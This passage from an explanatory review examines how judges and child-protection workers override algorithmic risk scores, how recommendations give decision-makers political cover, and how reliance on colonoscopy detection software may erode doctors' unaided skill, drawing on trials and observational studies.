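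By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the score. On average, their overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and rearrests among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release, though this estimate is imprecise (roughly 41% to 97%).

The other 10% of judges were more accurate than the score. About a third of all judges produced smaller gaps than the score did between white and non-white defendants who posed the same risk. Judges who were more accurate than the score were also more likely to produce smaller gaps, so there is no sign here that judges gave up accuracy for racial fairness.

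In a survey, the less accurate judges said they gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race when setting money bail, while the more accurate ones said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and what a defendant could afford. The score did not include those last three facts, so some judges apparently do recognise a "broken leg", a fact missing from the score that justifies overriding it. But a court would find it hard to let only those judges override, because experience, politics and legal training did not predict who was accurate, and the estimates for individual judges are imprecise.

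### Randomized trials of a bail score

Two trials tested what happens when judges receive the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a score based on a defendant's age and criminal history. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge would see it. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes this as the first real-world trial of its kind. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests. Seeing the PSA raised the judges' agreement with its recommendations from about 70% to 75%, but did not make their decisions measurably more accurate. Following the recommendations automatically would have been worse than leaving the decision to the judges, largely because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who would have caused no problem.

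This result may not contradict the findings from the mid-Atlantic city, because the two studies made different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues adjusted the score's threshold to match each judge's release rate. In Wisconsin, the PSA recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while judges imposed it in 25%. A score can rank defendants by risk better than a judge does and still produce worse decisions if its threshold is too strict. The tools and the courts also differed.

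*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 cases from a similar trial in Utah, where the PSA's recommendations were more lenient than the judges' decisions. The PSA recommended release without cash bail in about two-thirds of cases. Judges imposed cash bail on about 80% of those defendants when they did not see the recommendation and on 72% when they did. Seeing the recommendation made judges more lenient, but they still rejected it in most of these cases.

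Both trials may understate a score's effect over time. Judges saw the score in only some cases, so they could carry over what they learned from it to the rest. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 trials of algorithmic assistance accounted for such changes in behaviour. The Wisconsin researchers looked for carry-over and found none, but acknowledged that their test might have been too weak to detect it.

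### Scores in sentencing

It is harder to tell whether an override is a mistake in sentencing than in bail, because a sentencing judge has several legitimate aims, while a bail judge is supposed to consider only whether the defendant will miss court or commit a crime before trial. Stevenson and Doleac's *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024) studied the introduction of risk scores into sentencing. It found that judges changed their sentences in response to the scores, but also departed from the recommendations in systematic ways. The scores did not detectably improve public safety or reduce imprisonment.

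Stevenson and Doleac think the pattern of departures suggests that judges had other objectives. An obvious possibility is leniency toward young people. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so youth raises a risk score, but many judges consider it a reason for a shorter sentence. A judge who overrides the score for that reason may fully agree with its prediction.

That explanation is much less comforting when departures from the score differ by race. *HDSI's 5th Anniversary Keynote* (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, 2021), a summary of a talk by Stevenson, reports racial disparities both in the risk score and in how judges applied it. Correcting the software would therefore have solved only part of the problem.

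Lay people can also respond to risk scores differently depending on a defendant's race. In online experiments that Ben Green and Yiling Chen published in 2019, participants predicted how likely defendants were to cause problems if released. Seeing a risk score raised their estimates more for Black defendants and lowered them more for white defendants, and the estimates were still less accurate than the score alone. The participants were not judges, and their predictions did not affect whether any defendant was released.

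### Recommendations as cover for judges

In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) tested whether experts follow AI advice because doing so can reduce the consequences they face for a mistake. Most other explanations assume that experts follow the advice because they learn something from it.

Before June 2011, bail judges in Kentucky could hear whether a defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. A new law then recommended that they not require money bail from low- or moderate-risk defendants. The state did not change how it calculated the risk, so the recommendation gave judges no new information about a defendant. If judges cared only about information, the recommendation should not have changed their decisions.

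Albright compared about 131,000 cases from before and after the change. The comparison group was high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who did not have to post money rose by about 15 percentage points, from 31%. Part of this increase could reflect new information, because the law also required judges to consider the risk category, which some may have previously ignored. Albright estimates that judges were already using the category in about 80% of cases and, after accounting for the rest, finds that the recommendation itself made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common for defendants just below the high-risk cutoff.

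Albright explains this with a simple model. A judge requires money bail when

P × M > J × D

where P is the probability that the defendant will miss court or be rearrested if she does not require it, and M is the cost to her reputation if that happens. J is the probability that requiring money will keep him in jail, and D is the cost to her of having jailed him. Suppose P is 15%, M is 10, J is 50% and D is 2. The left side is 1.5 and the right side is 1, so she requires money. If the recommendation lets her share the blame with the legislature, M might fall to 6. The left side is then 0.9, and she lets him go without paying. The defendant is exactly as risky as before.

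The findings fit this model but don't prove it. Judges might also follow a recommendation because they think elected legislators are entitled to set bail policy, or because they must give a reason for departing from the recommendation. Having to give a reason probably deters them little, since a judge could just say "flight risk" to a court officer over the phone.

Elections provide some further evidence that judges respond to the threat of blame. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and missed court dates and rearrests hardly changed. A controversial release carried more risk for the judge in those weeks, while defendants were presumably no more dangerous than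 usual.

### Is cover a good thing?

If a released defendant commits a violent crime, a newspaper can name the judge who released him, but if a judge jails someone who would have caused no trouble, nobody finds out. A judge who wants to avoid criticism will therefore detain too many people. An AI recommendation to release can offset that pressure, because the judge can point to it if the decision is criticized.

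Judges may be detaining many people unnecessarily. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released missed court or were rearrested, which is about 13 of every 100 defendants who came before them. Angelova and colleagues estimate that releasing everyone would have raised this to about 15. On these figures, the 17 people detained would have added only one or two cases, so they were less risky on average than those released. The margin of error is wide, but there is little sign that the judges were detaining the riskier defendants.

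The same mechanism can also discourage leniency. A judge who releases a defendant despite a score-based recommendation to detain takes more of a risk than she would with no score. Albright mentions a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for his removal after a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime. The calls came partly because the bail was inconsistent with a risk assessment. Physicians who practise defensively respond to a similar fear of blame.

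Judges can also use a score to justify harsh decisions they already favour. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), based on interviews with judges in four large American criminal courts, describes how they selectively cited scores to legitimise punitive decisions. A judge who cites high scores and ignores low ones gains protection from criticism without deferring to the scores.

Cover is easiest to defend when the people who provide it accept responsibility for it. Kentucky's legislature made a political decision about where to draw the line, and it could have drawn a far stricter one from the same scores. About 90% of defendants fell into the low and moderate categories, although judges had been letting only 32% go without money bail. Voters could hold legislators to account for that decision more easily than they could a judge who makes the same choice quietly, case by case.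 The judge should still have to explain why she followed the recommendation for a particular defendant. If she says only that the law told her to, and the legislators say that judges were free to disagree, the defendant gets no explanation.

Even when a recommendation gives judges cover for a decision, they may not follow it. According to Stevenson and Doleac (2018), full compliance with Kentucky's recommendations would have raised the release rate by 37 percentage points, but it rose by only four.

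### The same recommendation in different counties

Kentucky's recommendation helped white defendants more than Black defendants with the same score. In an earlier version of the paper, Albright (2024) found that it increased lenient decisions by about eight percentage points less for Black defendants than for white defendants. There was no consistent gap between Black and white defendants with the same score before the change, but one appeared afterwards, specifically among defendants to whom the recommendation applied.

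Albright's analysis suggests that the gap between Black and white defendants came mainly from differences between judges, rather than from individual judges treating the two groups differently. About three-quarters of the gap disappeared once she allowed for differences between judges. Judges who saw more Black defendants followed the recommendation less often, whatever the defendant's race. Stevenson, quoted in The Intercept (2020), had explained an earlier finding by unequal treatment, saying that judges took "moderate risk" to mean low risk for a white defendant and higher risk for a Black one.

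An invented example shows how this produces a gap. One county has release recommendations for 900 defendants from group A and 100 from group B, and its judge rejects 10% of them in each group. Another county has release recommendations for 100 defendants from A and 900 from B, and its judge rejects 30% in each group. Together the two judges detain 120 people from A and 280 from B, although neither treats the groups differently.

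Albright suggests that judges in racially mixed counties may expect less political protection from the recommendation. This is a guess, and rural counties may have reacted differently for other reasons, since the link with race was no longer statistically significant once she accounted for whether a county was rural. In the invented example, training judges to treat everyone in their own courtroom alike would not have closed the gap, because both judges already did so, and the state would have to make the two counties more alike.

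### Overrides in child protection

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, receives about 15,000 calls a year reporting possible child abuse or neglect, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021). Workers decide which calls to investigate. They hear the caller's account and can look up records on the family, such as criminal history and earlier contact with child protection. The county's Allegheny Family Screening Tool condenses hundreds of these details into one risk score. The county's guidelines strongly encourage investigating calls with the highest scores.

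In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga and colleagues used a technical fault to study whether workers could recognise a bad score. The tool had miscalculated some of its inputs, so it showed workers some wrong scores, and the researchers could work out the correct ones afterwards. Workers were less likely to follow the tool when the score shown was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's permission to override it.

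This is some of the best evidence that experts outside medicine can catch a system's errors, because the errors were real and the workers did not know about the fault. They had the advantage of seeing the records the tool used, so a high score for a family with an uneventful history would have looked odd. However, the study shows only that workers could spot a miscalculated score. They may be worse at recognising when a correctly calculated score is a wrong prediction.

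Whether the workers' overrides also made decisions fairer is disputed. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites research that found that decisions based on the tool alone would have been racially biased, and that workers reduced the bias by overriding it. The tool's data may contribute to this bias, because families that rely on public services leave more records than those that pay for private help, and families already under heavy surveillance have more chances to be reported.

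But the tool never made decisions alone, so that finding compares workers' decisions with those a hypothetical automatic system would have made. Katherine Rittenhouse, Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan instead compared the county's decisions before and after it introduced the tool, and found that racial disparities had narrowed. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped develop the tool, which is a reason for other researchers to check the result, but their comparison is more useful to a county deciding whether to adopt such a tool.

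Both findings can be true. Suppose the investigation rate is 12 percentage points higher for Black families than for white families when workers decide alone, 15 points higher when the tool decides alone, and 8 points higher when workers use the tool. The disparity is then smaller than either the workers or the tool would produce alone. This could happen if the tool drew workers' attention to facts they had overlooked, and they corrected for its errors about other facts.

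A smaller gap isn't necessarily better. Workers could reduce it by dropping needless investigations, which would help families, or by ignoring serious reports about Black children, which would make those children less safe. To tell which happened, researchers would need to know what happened to the children whose cases workers did not investigate, and much abuse never comes to light.

*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* describes research in which the workers received minimal information about how the tool worked, thought it unreliable, and made a game of guessing its scores to learn more about it. The county did more to examine the tool than many institutions do. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) reports that the county commissioned an ethical review before introducing the tool and an independent evaluation afterwards. The paper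 also cites research finding that families and workers saw considerable benefit in some proposed uses of such tools.

### What the person can learn and contest

If a defendant thinks a decision based partly on a score is wrong, he first has to find out where it went wrong. Different people control the possible sources of error, and he needs different information to challenge each source.

| What may be wrong | Who controls it | What the defendant needs to know |
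|---|---|---|
| A fact used in the score, such as another man's conviction | Whoever keeps or enters the records | The facts used |
| The predicted risk | The developer | How often the score is wrong for people like him |
| The recommendation drawn from that risk | The legislature or court that set the threshold | The threshold and the reasons for it |
| The judge's response | The judge | Whether she saw the score, what she did with it and why |

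A defendant can most easily challenge a wrong fact, provided someone shows him the list of facts. The judge's response to the recommendation is often the hardest to challenge. In Kentucky, a judge could depart from the recommendation with a couple of words on the phone, and the court's data do not record what she and the officer discussed. The phrase "flight risk" gives a defendant nothing specific to answer. If he knew the judge was worried about his lack of a permanent address, he might reply that a charity would remind him of his court dates and take him to court. The Intercept reports that homeless clients of one such charity, the Bail Project, returned to court with its help, although Kentucky's tool counted the lack of an address against them.

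The defendant may also have no chance to speak before the judge decides. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges generally decided from the risk report before the hearing. The defendant then appeared by video from jail, usually for less than five minutes, and the judge typically asked him nothing. In the Utah trial, judges made the initial decision without a hearing, using the charges, a police officer's sworn account, any criminal record they looked up and, in some cases, the score. A later hearing could change the decision, but by then the defendant might have spent days in jail and lost his job.

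A legal right to human review does not solve this problem, because a human has already made the decision. In the first invented example, 250 people from group B are in jail because judges rejected a recommendation to release them. They need the judge's reasons and a prompt hearing before someone willing to reconsider those reasons.

Judges could give good reasons in every case without revealing the pattern. Each of those 250 detentions might look defensible by itself, and no defendant can see that judges detained only 100 people with the same score from group A. The court can find the pattern if it records each score, recommendation, decision and reason, then compares how judges treat people with equal scores. It would have to compare them across the whole state as well as for each judge, because in the two-county example neither judge's own record would show a difference between the groups.

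## Loss of skill among experts who rely on AI

A hospital that keeps an expert to check an AI system assumes that she could still do the work without it. Using the system every day might gradually make that assumption false. The worry rests on three premises:

1. To oversee an AI system, an expert must be able to judge a case without it.
2. Experts who routinely rely on AI get less practice at judging cases without it.
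3. A skill declines without practice.

If all three are true, routine reliance weakens the oversight that was supposed to make reliance safe.

How much unaided skill an overseer needs depends on the kind of error the AI makes. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, and software may draw a box around possible growths. The doctor can reject a box around a harmless reflection of light just by recognising the reflection, but to find a growth the software missed, she has to search the bowel without relying on it.

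There is some evidence that people practise less when help is easy to get. Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, found that people solving logic puzzles asked an AI for help more often when it was easier to get. Those who asked did worse once the help was gone.

Evidence that skill then declines is harder to find. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes an experiment in which 354 people solved fraction problems, some with an AI assistant that had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning. People who had used it did worse on the next three problems and gave up more readily. People are unlikely to forget fractions during one experiment, so the result probably reflects reduced effort more than lost skill. In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), professionals,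 including clinicians, describe their own skills fading over a longer period, but people are poor judges of such changes in themselves.

### Colonoscopy in Poland

The best-known field evidence comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), a study of 19 doctors at four Polish centres. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI detection software and, as part of a trial, used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived and in the three months after.

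Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, the figure was 145 of 648 (22.4%). This is a fall of six percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5 points, and adjusting for the patients' age and sex did not remove it. Detection fell at all four centres.

Other measures changed less. The average number of adenomas found per patient fell from 0.54 to 0.43, which could be due to chance, and the number of advanced adenomas found hardly changed. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* argues that this is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. But advanced adenomas were so rare that the study could have missed a large fall in their detection.

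The more serious problem is that other changes in the same months could have caused the decline. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have searched more quickly (nobody recorded how long they took). Detection rates also fell most at the two centres where they had been highest, as one would expect if those high rates had been partly luck. The study had no comparison group of centres that did not introduce AI.

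The study's figures are evidence against lack of practice as the cause. The doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience and still did 648 colonoscopies without AI in the second period. They are unlikely to have lost a skill through disuse when they were still using it almost half the time. With the software on, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, no better than before it was introduced. This could be because the patients had fewer adenomas, or because the doctors had begun to search less carefully whether the software was on or off.

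Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who are used to the software become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when the software was running. If they are right, the doctors' attention changed rather than their skill, and attention might recover much faster than a lost skill.

### Norway, Japan and the randomized trials

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without detection software, then with it, and then without it again. The Norwegian figures count patients with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, while the Polish figures count patients with an adenoma.

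| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Unaided detection did not change significantly in either Norwegian group. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall to about 23%, so the trial does not rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. The trial also tested doctors after they had stopped using AI, whereas the Polish doctors were switching between working with and without it. Pedersen and colleagues think the harm may disappear once doctors stop using the software.

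In a Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) reported on a hospital that installed computer-aided detection software in half its examination rooms, so doctors worked with and without it over the same three years. The doctors' unaided detection did not decline, and those who had been good at finding adenomas continued to improve. However, the study was not randomized, and three years of ordinary learning could have hidden some loss of skill.

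The evidence that software helps while it is running is much stronger. In the randomized trial described earlier, the software raised detection from 40.4% to 54.8%, though Sánchez notes that the gain was mainly in small adenomas and that the trial did not measure cancers or deaths. According to HMP Global Learning Network, a conference study found that bowel cancers diagnosed 6 to 36 months after a colonoscopy fell from 0.21% of patients to 0.11% once AI was in use. The result is encouraging, but the study compares two periods, so it has the same weakness as the Polish study.

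The randomized trial does not contradict the Polish result, because it compared patients examined with and without software and did not track how doctors' unaided performance changed. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some trials exaggerate AI's benefit because the doctors in them had already become worse at working without it. A large American study avoids that problem by using a baseline from before the software arrived. Calafiore (2026) reports in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* that detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at veterans' hospitals that received the software and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at those that did not. The difference between the two changes suggests a gain of about five percentage points, well below the 14 in the randomized trial.

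### Trainees who never learn, or learn the wrong thing

*Deskilling* is the loss of a skill an expert once had. *Educational Strategies for Supervision of AI Use* distinguishes it from *never-skilling*, in which trainees fail to acquire the skill because AI does the work for them, and *mis-skilling*, in which they learn the system's errors.

*AI as Teammate* (2026) argues that deskilling is easier to detect than never learning a skill or learning the AI system's errors. It is also, in principle, the easiest of the three to remedy, by restoring the lost practice. A hospital can compare a deskilled expert's results with her earlier ones. A trainee who never learned the skill has no earlier skilled work to compare against, and a trainee who has learned the system's errors will pass any test that uses the system's answers as the key.

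Experiments on learning with AI give mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes one in which software engineers who learned a new programming library with AI scored 17% lower on a later quiz. In another, with 211 people, access to an AI assistant improved scores on a test taken without it. In both, people who used AI to understand the material kept more of what they learned than those who had it do the work. But participants chose how to use it, and the better learners may have been more likely to use it for understanding.

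AI has not clearly harmed medical trainees' skills so far. *Modern artificial intelligence and large language models in graduate medical education* describes eight French radiology trainees whose accuracy on chest X-rays rose from 81% to 86% with AI and returned to its earlier level without it.

*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three doctors who had trained in colonoscopy with AI and three who had trained without it. In each doctor's first 1,000 unaided examinations, the AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the others in 30.3%. The study covered 6,000 patients but only six doctors, so one gifted trainee could account for much of the difference.

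In the same study, the AI-trained doctors found sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that can also become cancerous, in 12.5% of patients, compared with 7.1% for the others. Detection software helps less with these lesions, and the American hospitals found no more of them after adopting it. The result is therefore rough evidence against mis-skilling, since trainees who had learned to look only for what the software marks should be bad at finding them. Mis-skilling can still happen, as it did to the physicians who learned false labels in the experiment with an invented disease.

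### Is the lost skill still needed?

Some loss of skill may be harmless if the tool is better and always available. Few people mind that calculators have made them worse at long division. In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe the change as "skill reallocation". A doctor who no longer has to scan every frame for growths can concentrate on exposing more of the bowel and deciding which growths matter. They consider this unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the skills people need when the software is missing, impaired or misleading.

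Suppose AI helps a department find adenomas in five more patients per 100, but doctors who are used to it find them in six fewer per 100 when it is off. The department still finds adenomas in more patients than it did before adopting AI if the software is on for more than about 55% of patients. If AI helps find them in 14 more per 100, as in the randomized trial, that threshold falls to 30%. Rare breakdowns are therefore a weak reason to preserve unaided skill in colonoscopy, and most examinations can wait until the software is working again.

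Van de Sande and colleagues also compare the change to autopilot, which suits their argument less well. In a reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori cite research in which heavy automation weakened pilots' ability to fly by hand, which a pilot may need within seconds. A radiologist checking for a bleed before a patient receives t-PA is closer to the pilot's position.

Software can also fail without anyone noticing. Sánchez describes a sepsis warning system, already in use, that performed poorly when outside researchers tested it. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, it would rank the patient with sepsis as higher risk only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Doctors who routinely used the system had not noticed its decline, so their skill was no substitute for measuring its performance. Deskilled doctors would be even less likely to notice such a failure.

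Unusual patients may depend mostly on the expert's own skill. AGA's *AI assistance does not improve adenoma detection in Lynch syndrome, trial finds* reports that AI did not significantly help expert centres find adenomas in people with Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition that greatly increases the risk of bowel cancer. The experts may have been so skilled that the software made little difference. If a hospital let its doctors' skill decline because the software helps most patients, it could put people with Lynch syndrome at risk.

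The objection also holds only if the tool can do the whole task. Colonoscopy software can mark only what the camera shows, so it will miss a growth behind a fold that the doctor never exposes. The objection is stronger for scan reading, where a system may analyze the same images as the radiologist and be far more accurate. If she can no longer correct more errors than she introduces, a hospital might reasonably let that skill lapse. But the hospital could not then present her as a safeguard against the system's errors, or fairly blame her for missing them.

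### Practice, testing and staged access

To counter this loss of skill, van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular work with the AI switched off. But if AI helps doctors find adenomas in five more patients per 100, switching it off one day in ten means that they miss adenomas it would have helped them find in about one patient in 200 overall. Practising on simulations and recorded cases avoids this harm to patients.

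But practice without AI may not be enough. The Polish doctors worked without AI almost half the time, so if AI did cause their decline, frequent unaided work did not prevent it. Experts may also keep their skill but not use it when the software is on, as the breast-screening readers in the eye-tracking study seem to have done.

Periodic testing would show whether unaided skill is declining. *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, a European position statement by Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, recommends monitoring detection rates before, during and after AI is introduced, and considering withdrawal of the software if it does harm. Hospitals should measure performance with and without AI separately, because in the puzzle experiment by Wu and colleagues, assisted results overstated what people could do alone.

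One doctor's ordinary patient records usually contain too few cases to show whether her skill has declined. To have an 80% chance of picking up a fall in her detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%, a hospital would need about 820 of her unaided colonoscopies from before it introduced AI and another 820 from after. The Polish doctors averaged about 42 before and 34 after. A department can pool its doctors' results, but a fair test of an individual needs recorded examinations or old scans with known answers. Courts have no equivalent set of bail cases with known answers, so judges' unaided skill could decline without anyone being able to prove it.

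*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving trainees access to AI in stages. Medical students would learn how diseases work before relying on AI, and doctors in specialist training would state their own reasoning before seeing its output. Mori and colleagues also want doctors to have basic competence before they use AI, but do not recommend when trainees should start, because there is too little evidence.

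Keeping AI from trainees could harm their patients, since the inexperienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps with it while the experienced ones did not. For scans, a better compromise is to have trainees give their own reading before seeing the AI's answer, because the patient still benefits from the system. This order is harder to keep in a live colonoscopy, where the software's boxes appear immediately. A trainee could search a section of bowel unaided and then recheck it with the software on, but the examination would take longer.

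### Whose duty is it to maintain the skill?

Doctors have always had a duty to stay competent, and one could argue that AI does not change that duty. A doctor who notices that she depends on the software should practise without it, just as a surgeon who rarely performs an operation should practise it or refer the patient elsewhere.

A doctor who relies on AI often cannot tell that her skill has declined, because she sees too few cases to measure it and cannot see what she would have missed without the software. Her hospital decides when the software is on, how many patients she sees and whether she has paid time for practice. It also benefits from any time the software saves. The hospital should therefore bear the main duty, which is to test her unaided skill and make time for her to restore it. The doctor should take the tests honestly, act on the results and say so if she is no longer fit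 to work without the software. A doctor in her own practice would have to take on both roles, perhaps using recorded cases from a professional society.

Current rules only partly reflect this division. The EU AI Act will require institutions to assign oversight to competent people, but someone who is competent when appointed may not still be competent five years later. In June 2026 the American Medical Association adopted policies calling for physician oversight of AI and regular audits of the tools that insurers use to review care. As described in Physicians Practice's *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (2026), the policies include no test of whether physicians can still do the work without AI.
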